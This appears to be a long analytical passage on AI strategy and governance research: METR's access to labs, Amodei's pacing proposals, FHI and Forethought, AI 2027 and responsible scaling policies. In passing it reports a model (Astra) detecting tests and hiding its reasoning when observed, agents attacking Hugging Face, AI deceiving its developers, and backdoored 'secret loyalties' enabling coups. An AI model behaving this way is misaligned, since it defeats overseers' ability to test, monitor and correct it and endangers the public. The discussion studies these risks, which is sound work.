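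One commenter thought the report could not count as independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR next time, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. Others noted that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that even a restricted outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone. METR's reputation got its staff inside OpenAI but did not give them control over what they examined.

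In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more permanent arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed it, as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports.

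UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that by mid-October, six METR researchers had work laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove information such as customer data and details of model design, but METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the reason. ARC Evals had no such right in 2023. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

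Anthropic did not insist on a commercially neutral evaluator, however. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic would pay directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR, a charity, meets that standard, but charities may not be able to supply enough evaluators for a whole industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had been one of Politico's main critics in 2023, asked CNBC who was going to pay for the work.

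The pledges also depend on whether employees feel free to talk to the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

METR's November report on Anthropic, from a separate project that began before the pledge, had a different problem because Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Over about 11 weeks, the company had given METR internal data, including scores for unreleased models. McCandlish said publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Some of the redacted material concerned what might slow progress,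 which readers would need to judge how long the faster pace could last.

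## Strategic work that went undone

METR could estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, but deciding whether Anthropic should slow down also requires a view of what rivals will do and what safety researchers would achieve with extra time. Generalist groups used to do much of this analysis. If they did less of it after 2020 and nobody took over, the field lost some of that analysis, even if the specialists took no money or staff from anyone.

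### What a test result leaves open

A tester might correctly find that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack with little help, which is beyond the level its developer had called dangerous. Several decisions would still remain.

- Who should act. The developer can hold the model back, but a government may want a say, and it can have one only if someone tells it about the result.
- Whether the company may go on using the model internally. A model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.
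- Whether to slow down work on the next model, and what the staff should do with the time.
- What rivals will do if the company slows down, and how it would find out.
- Whether to publish the result, which would warn defenders but also show thieves what the model is worth.
- What evidence would justify starting again.

The rivals' behaviour alone can reverse the decision. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of a catastrophe depends on which company finishes the next model first. If the leading developer goes ahead now, the risk is 10%. If it waits six months and its closest rival also waits, both learn enough to reduce the risk to 4%. If it waits and the rival doesn't, the less careful rival finishes first and the risk is 15%. If *q* is the chance that the rival waits, then waiting gives an average risk, in per cent, of

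4*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 15 − 11*q*

This is below 10 only if *q* is above about 45%. The test result helps to estimate the 10%. The 4% depends on how much safety research can achieve in six months, and the 15% depends on the rival's habits. Estimating *q* takes some knowledge of politics and competition law, and of whether each company could check that the other had stopped.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts that OpenAI found its Astra model extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test further. Astra detected that it was in a test about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was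 reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Better tests might have reduced the testers' doubt, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much doubt was acceptable while its competitors kept working.

### How FHI opened new topics

Sandberg describes FHI's method as finding topics that deserved attention before they had any, showing that they mattered, inventing the concepts needed to study them, and handing them to others as they matured. A data or testing organization can't easily do this, because it needs to know what to measure. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. At that time nobody could have tested a model for most of the dangers the book described.

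FHI also mixed disciplines, which helped its researchers notice problems that fell between them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied estimates of the chance that a particle accelerator could destroy the planet. They pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the risk itself. The total is

risk = (risk if the argument is right × chance it is right) + (risk if it is wrong × chance it is wrong)

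Suppose physicists put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possible error then adds a risk of one in ten million, 100 times their estimate. The same reasoning applies when a model passes a safety test.

FHI helped to start the fields of existential risk studies and AI governance. It held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. FHI's staff also came to think that companies and governments might not use even a complete technical solution to AI safety, which led to the programme that became GovAI.

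Bostrom published on existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed, although Ough's magazine article credits the institute with the concept. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early group, and that its outside associates did much of the work of building these fields.

His main lesson about money is that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. In FHI's early years, its few researchers sometimes wrote about less relevant subjects to pay the bills and had to produce papers that other academics would recognize. *Superintelligence* still appeared three years before Open Philanthropy's first major grant. FHI's main funder until then was the Oxford Martin School, which gave about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. That isn't much for nine years, but the school committed it for several years at a time and wanted FHI to look at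 long-term, overarching questions.

FHI may be hard to replicate. Sandberg quotes a colleague who thought it had depended on a few rare people and their intellectual culture, so an administrator who copied its structure would probably fail. Sandberg also saw a benefit in FHI closing when it did, because organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that newer ones need.

### Forethought and its funding

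Forethought, a macrostrategy group that started in mid-2024 and announced itself in 2025, is the clearest attempt to resume FHI's work. Its four founders include the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, formerly of Open Philanthropy. Forethought's *Donate* notes that FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team no longer exist, and quotes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calling Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to FHI and the worldview team. Forethought started within months of FHI's closure, but the worldview team continued for another year, so Forethought can't have begun as that team's replacement.

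Its founders thought that AI might soon automate most AI research and that society was unprepared for the many problems this would bring besides misaligned AI. One is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. A coup today depends on soldiers and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, they might obey whoever controlled them. Someone inside a developer could also give a model a "secret loyalty" that an ordinary capability test would not reveal, training it to behave normally until it had a chance to help the person it secretly served.

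Forethought also studies intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. Its researchers distinguish three kinds. In a software explosion, AI systems improve only the algorithms and run on existing chips. In a broader kind, they also design better chips, and in the broadest, they build more chip factories too. The three kinds call for different plans because a software explosion could happen inside one company before outsiders noticed, while one that needed new factories would be hard to hide and would favour countries with strong manufacturing.

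A simplified model shows what decides whether software alone is enough. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of software then takes

2^((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and there is no explosion. The model leaves out the fact that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, which could slow things down even if *r* is high.

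Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to expand and operate until June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue without expanding. The group's basic 2026 budget, for about 13 full-time staff, was $4.1 million, slightly more than GovAI had spent in 2023. A new group doing very abstract work had therefore found substantial support. But its leader expected a lack of money to limit hiring. Because the work was unusual, most of the funding had to come from private donors who already shared Forethought's outlook, and they didn't give enough to easily fill the gap. The leader also called Forethought a high-variance bet whose value was hard to estimate even roughly.

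Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors. Good Ventures, the foundation that usually acts on Coefficient Giving's recommendations, had recently confirmed that Forethought didn't suit its preferences. Its reasons are not public. This problem differs from the one in the earlier model of noisy impressions, because professional grantmakers had judged the work and liked it.

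### The scenario AI 2027

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By late 2027 the company's staff have evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a Chinese project is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue or slow down.

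*AI 2027* in effect works through the decisions in the earlier example. In one ending, the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and the company regains control of its systems, but a few people end up with enormous power. Semafor's *View* summarizes the forecast as one in which "Humanity doesn't make it", which leaves out the second ending and its problem of concentrated power.

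Unlike a trend line or a survey, a scenario like this has to specify who knows what at the moment of decision. But it is only one path among many, and a vivid scenario can make readers overrate its chances. Nobody can check the decisive part in advance, because it concerns how a handful of frightened people would behave.

### Whether anyone else was studying these topics

Forethought's staff say that most earlier work concentrated on misalignment and that subjects such as coups were particularly neglected. They have an interest in saying so, and the claim is weak for intelligence explosions. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in the 1960s, and Bostrom wrote about the idea at length in *Superintelligence*. In 2023, Davidson covered part of the subject in a report for Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher. Work on the subject had therefore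 moved to a funder and a company while FHI was shrinking, and Davidson later continued his part of it at Forethought.

The claim that strategic work went undone is stronger for coups carried out with AI. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda at FHI listed lasting totalitarian rule among the extreme risks from AI, and OpenAI promised in its charter that year not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. But it is hard to find detailed public work from 2022 to 2024 on how such a coup might happen and which safeguards would stop it. AI companies were badly placed to do this work because their own leaders are among the people who might seize power.

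80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, now ranks extreme concentration of power as the second most pressing problem. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the new ranking. This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence that the problem deserves its rank, partly because a Forethought researcher, Rose Hadshar, presented 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem on the EA Forum.

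Hadshar's experience suggests that research is harder outside an organization. She spent a couple of years on AI governance research, alone or in loose collaborations, before she joined Forethought. Finding and juggling projects took so much attention that it was hard to think properly, and she believes her work became much better once she had colleagues. Many of FHI's former staff kept doing research after the institute closed, so their ideas were not lost, but some may have had the same trouble.

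Forethought is much smaller than FHI was at its peak, and Hadshar counted six researchers at Forethought, with "fairly correlated views". Some of the interrupted subjects returned. FHI had begun a programme on digital minds in its last years, and Forethought wanted money to investigate digital rights. Forethought also planned to work on space governance with Ord. Work on subjects like these was probably delayed by a few years, and there are probably fewer people to disagree with one another about them.

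That loss would be small if most such work were bad. Hadshar reports that some of her colleagues think most research on AI futures is of low quality and "won't matter at all". She agrees that people can easily spend all their time on interesting but pointless questions, though she worries that too much concern with impact kills curiosity. Her colleagues chose this research as a career, so they presumably think a small part of it is very valuable. A donor who shares their view has reason to fund a few excellent people, but little reason to rebuild the field at its old size.

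### A testing group's strategy

Specialists also did strategic work. On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) proposed that AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies, in a post now titled *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Each company would state in advance which test results would mean further scaling is unsafe and which protections it would need. It would also explain how it will test, commit to pausing if its protections fall behind, and let outsiders verify that it is keeping these commitments.

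The proposal was meant to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if they didn't, so each side could expect to be proved right. For AI that could automate AI research, ARC Evals thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and that a company might commit to pausing indefinitely until those advances were made.

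ARC Evals also considered what a careful company should do if its rivals rushed ahead. The company might in some cases keep scaling once it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was still scaling and that this was no longer safe.

This is plainly strategy, and it covers much of the list of open decisions above. It also reached companies quickly. Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind a week earlier, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, complained that campaigners for a pause lacked a coherent policy and argued that this was one.

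However, people other than testers also contributed ideas. ARC Evals credited ARC's Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Both had broad interests, and ARC Evals, a specialist organization, gave them a practical tool to build a strategy around. They might have found it harder to make the proposal concrete inside a group that had never tested a model.

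Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, defended starting before the research was finished, arguing that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release a basic version of a product and then improve it. If he was right, waiting for the generalist groups to finish their research would have taken too long.

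Companies can weaken their voluntary commitments by revising them. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that the third version of its policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. ARC Evals had foreseen the pressure from rivals three years earlier, and had said from the start that voluntary policies, which could not remove that pressure, would not be enough.

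A danger for which no test exists also cannot trigger a policy that depends on tests. Forethought's plans for 2026 included supporting technical research on how to detect secret loyalties, and handing its work on military command structures to organizations better placed to continue it. If researchers learn how to detect such loyalties, METR or a government institute could run the tests and companies could write the results into their policies. This would follow FHI's old pattern of starting work on a topic and then passing it to others.

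### The 2026 debate on pace

In 2021, experienced strategists still disagreed on questions including whether to slow AI down. By autumn 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons for one: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents might behave. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

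Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, and studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a reasonable argument about experiments on models, but it doesn't justify the lack of other preparation. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Lawyers could study that problem without a powerful model, and some had. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that when one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the other leading developers should pause related work too, and they discussed whether competition law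 would allow it.

Many of the practical tools for pacing AI development were still missing. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter that asked the government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which suggests that those tools did not yet exist. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, took the letter to mean that the country should build the option to slow down before it knows whether it will need it.

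#### Choosing a measure and a speed limit

Companies that agree to limit progress need a way to measure it. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that OpenAI suggested one in November 2026, when it published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining, the main training run. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, and it equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7. A company can calculate perplexity exactly, but it would not measure capabilities the company adds to a model after pretraining.

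In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a speed limit as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and pacing. Under this limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic would try a shorter wait of 14 days and had delayed pretraining of its next model until January.

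A rough calculation shows how much the length of a required wait between models matters. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to develop and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, because better AI does the work. Five generations would take 233 days with no wait, about 10 months with a 14-day wait before each one, and about 22 months with a 90-day wait. A 90-day wait also limits the company to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Neither rule limits how much better each generation is, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps.

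The right length depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which is the unknown *r* in the earlier model. Generalists had spent years making this question precise but had not answered it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the dispute. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Ramez Naam responded to fears of an intelligence explosion by arguing that AI still automated only short pieces of research and that progress was becoming more expensive. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, called the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He thought the AI Futures Project had done some of the best work on it, but noted that even its researchers had low confidence in their answer.

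#### Rivals and the choice of a goal

Politics was a harder problem than measurement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's conditions on China, which included restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei was asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. There may be good reasons for both policies, but a strategist would want to know how far each undermines the other.

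One generalist group, the AI Futures Project, did have a plan ready. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay, it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause frontier development for a couple of years and check that nobody cheats. Semafor's reviewer found it a bit like a fairy tale because it relied on leaders who would set aside politics and greed. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* objected more to its economics, which included growth of 50% in 2032 and then an average of 100% a year until 2037. A negotiator who believes none of the growth figures can still use such a plan if its methods for catching cheats would work.

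The debate also left the goal unclear. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this left open whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined, a question Alexander had asked Amodei to answer. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi wrote that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027.

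Earlier research had settled more about when to slow down than about how. Muehlhauser held in 2023 that the ability to slow down later matters most. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, took a similar view that November, but argued that developers should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. Three and a half years after Muehlhauser's list, the mechanisms he had wanted were still not ready. More strategy research might have produced better designs for them, but only governments and companies could have built them.
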